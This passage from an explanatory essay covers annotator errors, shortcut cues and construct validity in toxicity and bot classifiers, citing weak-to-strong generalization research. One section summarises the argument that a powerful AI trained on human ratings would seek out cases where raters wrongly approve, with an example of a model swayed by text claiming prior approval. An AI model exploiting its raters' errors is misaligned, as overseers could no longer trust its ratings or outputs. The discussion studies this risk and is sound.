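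The example uses one accuracy for each annotator. The full method uses two: *sensitivity*, the chance that the annotator calls a toxic post toxic, and *specificity*, the chance that the annotator calls a harmless post harmless. Raykar and colleagues also train a classifier at the same time, and its prediction from the text counts as further evidence about each post. An annotator's answer then works like a weighted vote, with the weight

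logit(sensitivity) + logit(specificity), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Ann's weight is 5.9, and Ben's and Cal's are 1.7 each, so her answer outweighs both of theirs together.

The calculation assumes that, among texts of the same true category, each annotator is equally reliable on every text and annotators err independently of one another. In footnotes, Raykar and colleagues admit that neither assumption is quite true of their main example, radiologists reading medical scans. Some radiologists are better at spotting certain kinds of cancer, and almost all recognise an advanced cancer.

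Errors that annotators share can make the method fail. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 posts are toxic, 200 are harmless posts in the dialect, and 400 are other harmless posts. Ann labels every post correctly. Ben and Cal label all 200 dialect posts toxic and the rest correctly. The majority vote therefore marks 600 posts toxic. Ben and Cal match it on every post, while Ann seems to miss a third of the toxic posts. The next round gives the same figures, so the algorithm stops with Ann rated the worst of the three, although only she made no errors.

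If Ann had made the same mistake as Ben and Cal, all three would have agreed on every post, and their answers would have given no sign of a problem. Adding a classifier wouldn't help, because it could learn to treat the dialect's vocabulary as a sign of toxicity and repeat the mistake. The company would need other evidence, such as the lawyers' opinions on some of the dialect posts.

### Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

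The calculations above describe an ideal classifier with unlimited labels. A real classifier has limited labels and usually starts from a language model that has already learned a lot from other text. That earlier learning might help it overcome even systematic errors in the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could train future AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge, so as a stand-in, they had small language models label the training data for larger ones.

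They first trained a small model, the supervisor, on a dataset's correct labels. The supervisor then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done, which gave them a ceiling. They measured the student's success by the *performance gap recovered*:

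(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. The language tasks in the table are 22 yes-or-no datasets on subjects such as sentiment, ethics and common sense.

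| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, ordinary training | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Language tasks, with a confidence term in the loss | Nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases when the two models were close in size |
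| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The confidence term rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they disagree with the supervisor's labels. Unlike an ordinary loss, it can train the student to depart from a systematic error in those labels, but it can also strengthen a mistake the student already makes.

*Weak to Strong*, a report by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, repeated the experiment with two openly available models and found consistent gains over the supervisor on 21 language datasets. Most attempts to improve the method failed, and only a version of the confidence term showed signs of helping consistently.

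These experiments don't show models becoming more accurate than people. The "correct" labels for sentiment and for preferred chatbot answers come from people, so on those tasks a successful student got closer to human labels than its supervisor had. The preference task is probably the closest to toxicity labelling, because the model also has to predict people's judgements, and it had the poorest results. Burns and colleagues don't know why, but they raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without any ratings.

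The larger models may also have seen similar questions and answers in their earlier training, which would make the tasks easier. To check whether the effect depends on this, Burns and colleagues tried an image task in which the student had previously learned from unlabeled pictures. The supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered about 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

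### How far the students copied mistakes

The students repeated many of their supervisors' errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if both gave some of the same wrong answers. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But the researchers needed the correct labels to find that peak, so a company with only its annotators' labels could not do the same.

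Burns and colleagues say that ordinary training on unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation, with none of the gap recovered. Students can therefore outperform their supervisor partly because training stops before they learn to reproduce its labels exactly. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they can represent more complicated patterns. With limited data, the larger models seem to have learned to do the task correctly more easily than they learned a small model's particular mistakes.

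Burns and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the kind of error while keeping the accuracy of the labels the same. They used a language model to turn science questions into lists of numbers. The supervisor received only some of the numbers and the student received all of them, so the student could have reproduced the supervisor's answers exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead introduced the same number of errors by flipping correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

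They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to a supervisor's answers. The student trained on these answers was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. Training removed most of the random errors but not the supervisor's own mistakes, much as the calculations for an ideal classifier predict.

In another test, they added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's opinion of the answer. The student could now match its training labels just by reading that sentence. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence term.

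A toxicity dataset may contain cues that are nearly as easy for a model to use as that sentence. If annotators mark all swearing as toxic, a language model can learn their mistake from a few examples because it already represents swear words similarly. Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human writing may be better at imitating people than the student models in their experiments were at imitating small models. Their main results may therefore overstate how much a model can improve on human annotators.

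A model whose output repeats the errors in its labels may still contain information that could correct them. Burns and colleagues trained large models on a supervisor's labels, then froze the models and used correct labels to train a simple classifier on their internal activity. The classifier's average accuracy was 78%. Skipping the training on the supervisor's labels gave 72%, and training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. A company with a large set of doubtful labels and a smaller set from its lawyers could try something similar.

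Later work has studied when a student can outperform its teacher. The forum post *Weak to Strong Generalization* cites a theoretical result that this happens when the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved that it can happen even in simple two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, where the student differs from the teacher only in having many more units. The effect therefore doesn't require a pretrained language model, though they also found inherent limits to it.

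*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error. They imply that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that training for too long will make the student fit the teacher's mistakes. For the related problem of predicting quantities, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Without such assumptions, disagreement could equally mean that the student is worse.

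### The dispute over raters' errors

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that learning from human ratings has a basic flaw. Human raters, he writes, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers will also predict their errors. He concludes that a powerful system trained to get high ratings would seek out the cases in which raters wrongly approve. Only the claim about prediction applies to classifiers, which score texts and don't act on the world.

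In Davis's dialogue, an optimist called Simplicia doubts that errors in ratings must lead to disaster, and cites the MNIST result. In the comments, readers argued about whether such experiments count against Yudkowsky's claim. A critic pointed out that neural networks had coped with several patterns of wrong labels, including errors concentrated on an easily confused category. A defender replied that the correct label had never been less common than the wrong one in those experiments. When the two became equally common, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%.

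The critic answered that a mistake annotators make often, but less than half the time, is also a regular error and should have done more harm if Yudkowsky were right. The defender has the stronger argument. An ideal classifier ignores an error that annotators make 40% of the time and adopts one they make 60% of the time, and the experiments covered only errors made less than half the time. The critic also noted that accuracy started to fall well before the wrong label became as common as the right one. This shows that real classifiers don't always behave like ideal ones, but it doesn't suggest that regular errors are any safer.

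They also disagreed about the results of Burns and colleagues. The defender made a rough estimate from the paper's graphs for the language tasks. If the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 examples and the student disagrees with it on a tenth of those, the student makes 6 errors of its own. If the student also repeats 70% of the supervisor's 40 errors, it makes another 28. On these figures, 28 of the student's 34 errors come from learning the supervisor's mistakes.

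Another commenter objected that two models can make the same mistake without one copying the other, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose the ceiling model, which is the same large model trained on correct labels, would also have got 16 of those 40 examples wrong. Copying would then account for about 12 of the 28 shared errors. The defender's graphs don't show how the ceiling model did on these examples, so we can't work out the true figure from them. The critic of Yudkowsky's claim added that larger students repeated fewer errors, the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models always learned their raters' mistakes more thoroughly.

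Yudkowsky is right that a model that learned perfectly from ratings would reproduce every systematic error in them, since it would predict P(y|x) exactly. The experiments count against the stronger view that real models must get closer to this as they improve. But they are much weaker evidence about human raters, because the students did so well only when their supervisors' errors were hard to imitate. The commenter who objected to the defender's estimate also thought the tests with easily copied errors were the strongest reason to doubt that the main results apply more widely.

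The discussion also covered how to tell whether a model predicts raters or does the task itself. One commenter used an example from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a video shows only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". A model that predicts human answers might label the video an apple, while a model that recognises apples would not. A comparable test on the bus forum would be an abusive post that begins "The moderators have already approved this comment". If hurried annotators believe the claim and the lawyers don't, the model's score may show whether it follows the annotators or the lawyers.

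Finding such errors requires more accurate labels than those used for training. The defender praised Burns and colleagues for having them, and criticised a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, which used human ratings both to train a model to write summaries and to judge the results. The bus company could ask its lawyers to label 200 harmless-looking posts in the dialect, then count how many of the posts the lawyers consider harmless are flagged by its annotators and by its model. If the annotators flag 60% and the model 95%, training has made the annotators' mistake worse. If the model flags only 20%, it has learned to classify most of these posts correctly, even though most of the annotators' labels for them were wrong.

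## What models learn from the choice of texts and from incidental cues

The bus company's annotators could label any post, but they label only the ones the company shows them. Many different rules fit those labels equally well, so a model may learn one that the annotators would reject.

Suppose toxic posts are rare on the forum, so the company takes 100 that moderators removed from a quarrel about cancelling Route 14. It adds 100 harmless posts from other threads, and the annotators label all 200 correctly. Every toxic post happens to contain an insult and mention Route 14, and no harmless post does either. A classifier could then match all the labels either by flagging every post that contains an insult or by flagging every post that mentions Route 14.

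| New post | Annotators | Insult rule | Route 14 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an idiot would cut Route 14" | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| "Does Route 14 stop at the hospital?" | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| "The Route 9 driver is an idiot" | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| "Thanks for fixing the shelter" | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

The Route 14 rule gets two of the four new posts wrong, although the annotators made no mistakes. Holding out some of the 200 posts for testing would not reveal the problem, because both rules would score 100% on them. Which rule the model learns depends on its design and earlier training. The route number may well be easier to learn, since it looks the same every time and insults vary. If the company added ten harmless posts about Route 14, the Route 14 rule would get 10 of the 210 posts wrong, and training would favour the insult rule.

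Choosing posts by their content does not change P(y|x), because the annotators would give a post the same label however the company found it. It changes how often each kind of post appears in the sample. For a crude model like the one that registered only "genius", the best score for posts containing a cue c is

P(toxic|c) = Σ_x P(toxic|x) P(x|c).

The first factor comes from the annotators and the second from how the posts were collected. In the company's sample, every post that mentions Route 14 is toxic, so the best score for the cue is 1. If only 3% of such posts on the whole forum are toxic, the best score for the forum is 0.03.

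### Searching for abuse

Real datasets have this problem because abuse is rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain between 10 and 300 abusive ones, so researchers usually look for abuse where they expect to find it.

One widely used collection of about 16,000 tweets came from searches for words that tend to appear alongside abuse. Many of the tweets were about women as football commentators, and many of those were sexist. As a result, the words most strongly associated with abuse in the collection include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter collection that was closer to a random sample, the top words were nearly all swear words and slurs.

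Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the searched collection and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive, so by that count no more than about 7% of the flags were correct. The original annotators never labeled these tweets, but they seem very unlikely to have called most of them abusive. The search made mentions of football or sport a cue for abuse, and it would have done so even if every label in the collection were correct.

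The classifier's score on the collection itself did not reveal the problem. Its macro-F1 of 80.5 was surprisingly high for a dataset in which more than half of the abusive tweets contain no abusive word. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words that they considered irrelevant to abuse, the score fell to 74.7. The classifier had apparently been getting some of the difficult tweets right because they mentioned sport.

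The same classifier's macro-F1 was between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. Classifiers trained on the two largest datasets, which came from nearly random samples, lost only two or three points when each was tested on the other's dataset. The datasets also had different annotators and definitions, which could explain part of any drop. Wiegand and colleagues reduced this problem by merging each dataset's categories into "abuse" and "no abuse", but could not remove it.

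### Identity terms

A word can become a misleading cue even if nobody searches for it. Researchers at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, studied toxicity models trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*). Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

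The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training set, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was roughly

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58%.

If a model could use only the presence of the word "gay" to score a comment, the best score for comments containing it would be 0.58, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag them all. The cue came from how people on those pages used the word, and the collected comments reflected that usage. The annotators may have labelled all of these comments correctly.

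Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. The passages contained the overrepresented identity terms, and the team assumed that all of them were non-toxic. (They checked 1,000, and 99.5% were.) They trained a control model with the same number of randomly chosen passages added instead. They then tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting 51 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything".

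For each term, the researchers measured the gap between its rate of false flags and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose slightly with the random ones. The labels on the original comments had not changed, so this is good evidence that the choice of texts caused much of the problem. On ordinary held-out comments, the ROC AUC was 0.960 without the targeted passages and 0.959 with them, so a developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to prefer the less biased model.

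Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, describe the same problem as a form of selection bias. They give some training examples more weight than others, so that the data resemble a collection in which identity terms carry no information about the label. This method requires a list of identity terms but no new texts or labels.

These results are several years old and come from models much weaker than today's. Recent language models do better on similar tests but still make errors that depend on the group named. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that four of them had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on HateCheck, a set of test sentences about hate speech. When the researchers changed only the group named in a hateful sentence, the answer changed for 10.5% of the sentence templates with the worst model and 0.9% with the best.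 In these errors, a model misses a hateful sentence when it targets one group but catches it when it targets others, whereas Dixon's models wrongly flagged harmless sentences about certain groups. It is also much harder to tell which step introduced the cue in recent models, because they learn from enormous collections of text before anyone asks them about hate speech.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on texts that language models had written about 34 groups. GPT-5-mini's F1 for hate speech was 0.96 on texts about Christians and 0.75 on texts about Asian people. This gap is weaker evidence of an identity cue, because the texts about one group may have been harder to judge than the texts about another.

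### Cues from the people who wrote the texts

Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the searched data, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the style and favourite topics of three people. Limiting the number of tweets per account would have prevented this.

Annotators can leave similar traces if they write the texts themselves. They rarely do so for social-media datasets, but often do for datasets that test language understanding. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote roughly 5,500 science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them.

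Geva and colleagues first trained BERT to predict who had written an example. It identified the most productive OpenBookQA writer with an F1 of 0.80, and the top five writers in CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, with F1s between 0.76 and 0.91. On MNLI, a far larger dataset of sentence pairs, its F1s were below 0.5.

A model that can recognise writers may not use this ability to answer questions, so Geva and colleagues also tested BERT on questions by people whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size, for all five groups of writers they tried. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower for some groups and higher for others.

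To check whether the new writers' questions were just harder, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be surprising if difficulty were the whole explanation. For MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. Large datasets with many writers seem to suffer much less from this problem.

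The way the company assigns texts can create a cue similar to an annotator's writing style, even when annotators only label the texts and don't write them. If one strict annotator labels the whole thread about parking, the word "parking" will predict strict labels. The model could then learn to label posts about parking more strictly, even though no annotator judges parking differently from other subjects. Assigning posts at random would avoid this.

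### Bots and earthquakes

Failures are easier to recognise in bot detection than in toxicity detection, because whether a program runs an account is a question of fact. Bot detectors usually combine the text of an account's posts with other data, such as its number of followers, its age and whom it follows. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examines 11 datasets that researchers commonly use to train and test Twitter bot detectors.

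Complex models had reached nearly perfect scores on several of these datasets. Hays and colleagues tried to match them with decision trees, which sorted each account using at most four yes-or-no questions. On one popular dataset, cresci-2017, the single question of whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough for 98% accuracy. Calling every account a bot would have scored 76%. The table shows this rule and two others.

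| Dataset | What the simple rule checks | Its accuracy | Best published accuracy | Probable source of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | Whether the account has tweeted "earthquake" | 98% | 100% | The human accounts came from a study of tweets about natural disasters |
| twibot-2020 | Whether Twitter had verified the account | 82% | 87% | The collectors started from well-known users and labelled verified accounts human automatically |
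| caverlee-2011 | Mainly when the owner created the account | 91% | 99% | The collectors caught active spam accounts, which seldom last long |

In the earthquake case, the choice of accounts introduced the cue. The dataset's creators later confirmed where the human accounts had come from. In twibot-2020, the labelling also contributed, because verified accounts were labelled "human" without an annotator looking at them.

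If a simple rule works because bots are easy to spot, what a model learns from some datasets should also work on others. Hays and colleagues trained random forests, which are more flexible models, on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. They used only a few features that most of the datasets share, such as the number of followers and tweets. On new accounts from the training datasets, balanced accuracy was 71% to 83%. On the dataset left out, it was 52% to 62% in seven cases out of ten, when guessing would give 50%. It was 77% to 84% in the other three, but those datasets shared accounts with the training data or came from the same research groups.

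Hays and colleagues conclude that the detectors' predictions depend mostly on how researchers collected and labelled each dataset, and much less on any general difference between bots and people. Because the datasets contain different kinds of bot, such as spammers and fake followers, which could also explain poor transfer between them, they tested one kind at a time. Given only spam bots from seven datasets, a small decision tree could tell which dataset a bot came from with a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give about 14%. Real differences between spam campaigns could explain some of that, but the human accounts could also be matched to their datasets more accurately than by chance.

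Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), who include four of the five creators of the earthquake dataset, replied to this criticism in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They agree that a detector should not rely on how researchers found the accounts, but they consider it unfair to compare a rule made for one dataset with detectors made for general use. They also say that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, which researchers already knew to transfer badly, and then criticised the whole field.

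The objection about scope is fair, since some detectors look for groups of accounts that act together and need no labels. The objection about unfair comparison misses the main point, which is that a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a detector works. Hays and colleagues use their simple rules to show this, and say the rules themselves would make poor bot detectors. Their finding applies to any detector tested on these datasets, supervised or not.

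Transfer between datasets changes many things at once, so Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, created a cue on purpose. They chose training accounts so that, for instance, all the bots wrote cheerful tweets and all the humans wrote gloomy ones, then tested the classifier on gloomy bots and cheerful humans. Its accuracy on twibot-2020 was 5%, far worse than guessing, so it must have relied almost entirely on mood. The same classifier trained on a balanced selection reached 68%. When a language model rewrote training tweets to change only their mood, accuracy on the reversed test rose to 42% at best.

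Accuracy fell less on an older dataset, cresci-2015, from 95% to 57%, presumably because the classifier had stronger signs of automation to use. Some of these signs may be side effects of how the data was collected, since this is one of the datasets on which Hays and colleagues' simple rules did nearly as well as the best models.

Newer methods transfer better to unfamiliar datasets. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on twibot-2020 and a 2023 dataset of bots that use language models. Their own detector, which adapts a language model to the task and penalises it for keeping information that would reveal which dataset an account came from, classified 82% of the accounts correctly. GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model that received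 instructions but no training on the task, classified 47% correctly.

This is progress, but the detector may still be using collection cues. On twibot-2020 alone, it classified about 80% of the accounts correctly, roughly what Hays and colleagues achieved by checking whether an account was verified. The profile descriptions that the detector reads can include verified status, and one of its training datasets consists of verified celebrities, so it may have learned the same cue from the older datasets. Qiao and colleagues could check this by removing verified status and testing again.

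### When a cue does no harm

A developer might reply that none of this matters if the cue still works where the company uses the model. All classifiers rely on cues. Even "idiot" is only a sign of toxicity, since friends sometimes use it affectionately. If nine in ten posts about Route 14 really are toxic and that rate holds, a model that uses the route number will help moderators find toxic posts.

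The reply is right about average accuracy, as long as the classifier is used on posts from the same source as its training posts. Often the sources differ from the first day of use. Nobody runs an abuse detector only on the results of the search that produced its training data, and the football classifier failed on ordinary tweets even though the way people write had not changed. A cue can also stop working later, as will happen when the quarrel over Route 14 ends, or if a bot's owner learns of the earthquake rule and gets past it with one tweet.

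Even a cue that remains accurate on average can be unfair to some of the people it affects. Roughly 42% of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were harmless. A model that flagged them all would be right more often than wrong, but it would make it hard for gay people to mention their own lives. Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm depends on what happens to flagged comments. If a site deletes them, their writers suffer. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and then publish the harmless ones, those comments may appear sooner than everyone else's.

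Whether a cue is harmless depends on where the company uses the model and what it does with the scores. The labels contain no information about either. A company that wants to rely on a cue should at least know what the cue is.

### What transfer tests and edited texts can show

In a transfer test, a developer trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another. Wiegand and colleagues recommend this because a cue from one search is unlikely to appear in a dataset that someone else collected differently. But when the annotators and instructions change along with the texts, a poor result is hard to interpret, as were the toxicity detectors' low scores on code reviews. A good result is also ambiguous, because the datasets may share a cue, as they might with verified accounts.

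A more precise test is to change one detail of a text and compare the two scores. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of toxicity classifiers that called "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports toxicity scores of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna". Only the name differs, so it must have caused the difference in scores. A site with a threshold of 0.75 would flag only the sentence about Timberlake.

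Whoever runs the test must still judge whether the label should change. Some definitions of hate speech protect only certain groups, so replacing one group with another can correctly change the label. Asking the original annotators to label both versions would help explain the result. If their labels differ in the same way as the model's scores, the model may have learned the difference from them. If they give both versions the same label but the model doesn't, the model has learned a cue that they don't use.

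Edited texts can reveal only the cues that someone thinks of testing. Dixon and colleagues drew up their list of 51 identity terms by hand, and few people would have thought of adding "earthquake" to a list for bots. One way to find candidates is to rank words by *pointwise mutual information*, which for a word and the label "toxic" is

log [P(word|toxic) / P(word)].

For "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, the ratio of 3% to 0.5% is 6, so the score is the base-2 logarithm of 6, or about 2.6. A word that is equally common in toxic and harmless comments scores 0. A person has to read the list to separate misleading cues from useful ones, because a useful cue like "idiot" would also score highly. Fitting a very small decision tree, as Hays and colleagues did, serves the same purpose and also works for data other than words.

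Both methods look for single words or simple features, so they can miss subtler cues that a model may rely on, such as a writer's style. They also show only that a cue was available in the data, not that the model uses it. To find out whether its model uses the route number, the bus company could replace "Route 14" with "Route 9" in 100 posts and compare the scores.

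## Whether a social-media score measures what its name says

Suppose the bus company has dealt with the Route 14 cue, and its model agrees well with the annotators on new posts. The company calls the model's output a toxicity score, and a researcher averages the scores and announces that toxicity on the forum fell by a fifth over the summer. The scores support this claim only if they measure toxicity, and agreement with the annotators does not establish that. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and developers of classifiers can borrow most of their methods.

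### Measuring something without an answer key

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who both served on the committee, explained its main new idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

Some tests are easy to check. An employer who picks workers by how well they handle wooden blocks can later see how well they do the job. Job performance is the *criterion*, the outside standard that the test should predict. But suppose a psychologist thinks that patients who count the dots in a certain figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against psychiatrists' ratings of rigidity. A psychiatrist explains that one patient seemed easygoing, but that his leaning over to straighten a desk blotter tipped the rating. Counting dots may be as good a sign of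 rigidity as straightening a blotter. In such cases, Cronbach and Meehl write, the criterion is "no more valid than the test".

Annotators' labels for toxicity often have the same problem as the psychiatrist's ratings. A developer can't validate the model against the labels without first asking what makes the labels valid, and a better criterion would raise the same question.

Cronbach and Meehl propose collecting many kinds of evidence and asking which interpretation of the score fits them all. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. Anxiety explains this pattern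 better than ambition. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a construct, such as anxiety.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to algorithms that score people. They argue that many harms people attribute to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and how a system measures it. *Measurement* here includes every step from the idea to the number.

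### From an idea to an instrument

That route has two steps, and either can go wrong separately. People use "toxic" for insults, trolling, bullying and ordinary bad manners, so the bus company first has to choose one meaning and write it down, for instance "a comment that most members of this forum would find offensive". This written definition is the construct. The company then builds an instrument to detect it, which includes the labelling screen, the annotators, the rule for combining their answers, and the model. Nguyen and colleagues take the distinction between the loose idea and the chosen definition from political science, where researchers call them the background concept and the systematized concept.

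If the company chose the wrong meaning of toxicity, a better model will only detect the wrong thing more accurately. If it chose the right meaning but asked annotators about something else, it needs new labels. Treating the score as toxicity itself hides both problems. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "measurement by renaming" in *The Proxy Presumption*. They complain that researchers who study text often take a convenient number, such as the distance between two documents in a model's internal representation, and name it after a social concept.

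People who define a construct differently may draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. A result that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness therefore convinces the first that it doesn't. For contested constructs, Jacobs and Wallach require only that developers state which definition they are measuring, not that everyone agree on one.

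### What counts as evidence

*Content* evidence concerns whether a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. If the company's definition includes threats but its training posts contain none, the model may miss them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing texts from the full range of scores and comparing them with the definition. Li and colleagues suggest choosing clear, borderline and harmless examples in advance, then asking outside experts whether the model's ranking is plausible and which features of the texts seem to influence it.

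*Convergent* evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. The company could compare its scores with how often members report each post. But the other measure also needs evidence that it captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend but counts only new arrests as reoffending. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other software that also counts arrests, which would hide that none of them measures crime. Similarly, two toxicity classifiers trained on the same labels should agree whether or not the labels capture toxicity.

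A score should also be only as closely related to other things as the construct is, and evidence of this is called *discriminant* evidence. Suppose the company's scores correlate at 0.40 with the length of a post, which has nothing to do with toxicity as the company defines it. Then at least 16% of the variation in the scores (0.40²) is irrelevant to toxicity, by a calculation that Cronbach and Meehl apply to tests of creativity.

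In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared classifier scores with human judgements of stigma, a concept related to toxicity. Four psychologists labelled 470 excerpts from news articles and Reddit posts, and marked 87 as stigmatising people with a mental health condition. A toxicity classifier's scores correlated with these labels at only 0.064, with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so any relationship in this collection is weak. Classifiers for hate speech and sentiment did no better. Stigma often takes the form of pity or fear, without any insult. The researchers deliberately included difficult texts, so the correlation might be higher in an ordinary sample.

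This is mildly reassuring if the classifier is meant to detect only rudeness, but a researcher who used toxicity scores to track stigma would be measuring something else.

Jacobs and Wallach call evidence *predictive* when a measure predicts something that is related to the construct but played no part in building the measure. This is easy to confuse with test accuracy. For example, American hospitals use software to find the patients who most need extra care. The software predicts how much each patient's care will cost, and a developer could confirm that its predictions are accurate for new patients. But a comparison with health showed that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, because patients with less access to care cost less at the same level of illness. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. Testing the predictions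 against costs would never have revealed the problem.

Jacobs and Wallach also consider whether the scores look plausible, whether they support well-established hypotheses about the construct, and how their use affects people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their list to language models that grade other models' answers. Validity is a matter of degree, so the list doesn't set a threshold at which a score counts as valid.

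### What agreement with annotators establishes

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives much the same result. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too many is still reliable. Nguyen and colleagues argue that when there is no objective way to determine a text's correct score, a classifier's accuracy is better evidence of reliability than of validity.

Their reason is that researchers treat an annotator's labels differently when comparing them with a model's labels instead of another person's. Agreement between two annotators shows that different people can apply the instructions in the same way, and nobody assumes that either annotator is right. But when a model and an annotator label the same posts, engineers call the annotator's labels the gold standard and the model's agreement with them accuracy. Comparing the annotator with a program doesn't make the annotator more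 authoritative. Without separate grounds for trusting the labels, the agreement shows only that a program can repeat the labelling.

Agreement between the model and the annotators also shows that they respond to something in common. Cronbach and Meehl draw this conclusion about the psychiatrist and the dots, reasoning that if several tests correlate with the ratings, they all assess some common factor. For the bus company, that factor might be toxicity, swearing or sarcasm. Agreement is even less informative when the developer has trained the model on those annotators' labels, because training adjusted the model to agree with them.

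A score that changes at random from one day to the next can't track toxicity well, so poor agreement is a reason to doubt validity. Good agreement removes that reason, but it doesn't show that the score is valid. Support for validity has to come from elsewhere, such as a clear definition of toxicity, a question that matches the definition, and evidence that the labels relate to other things as toxicity should.

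### Perspective API's definition and its labels

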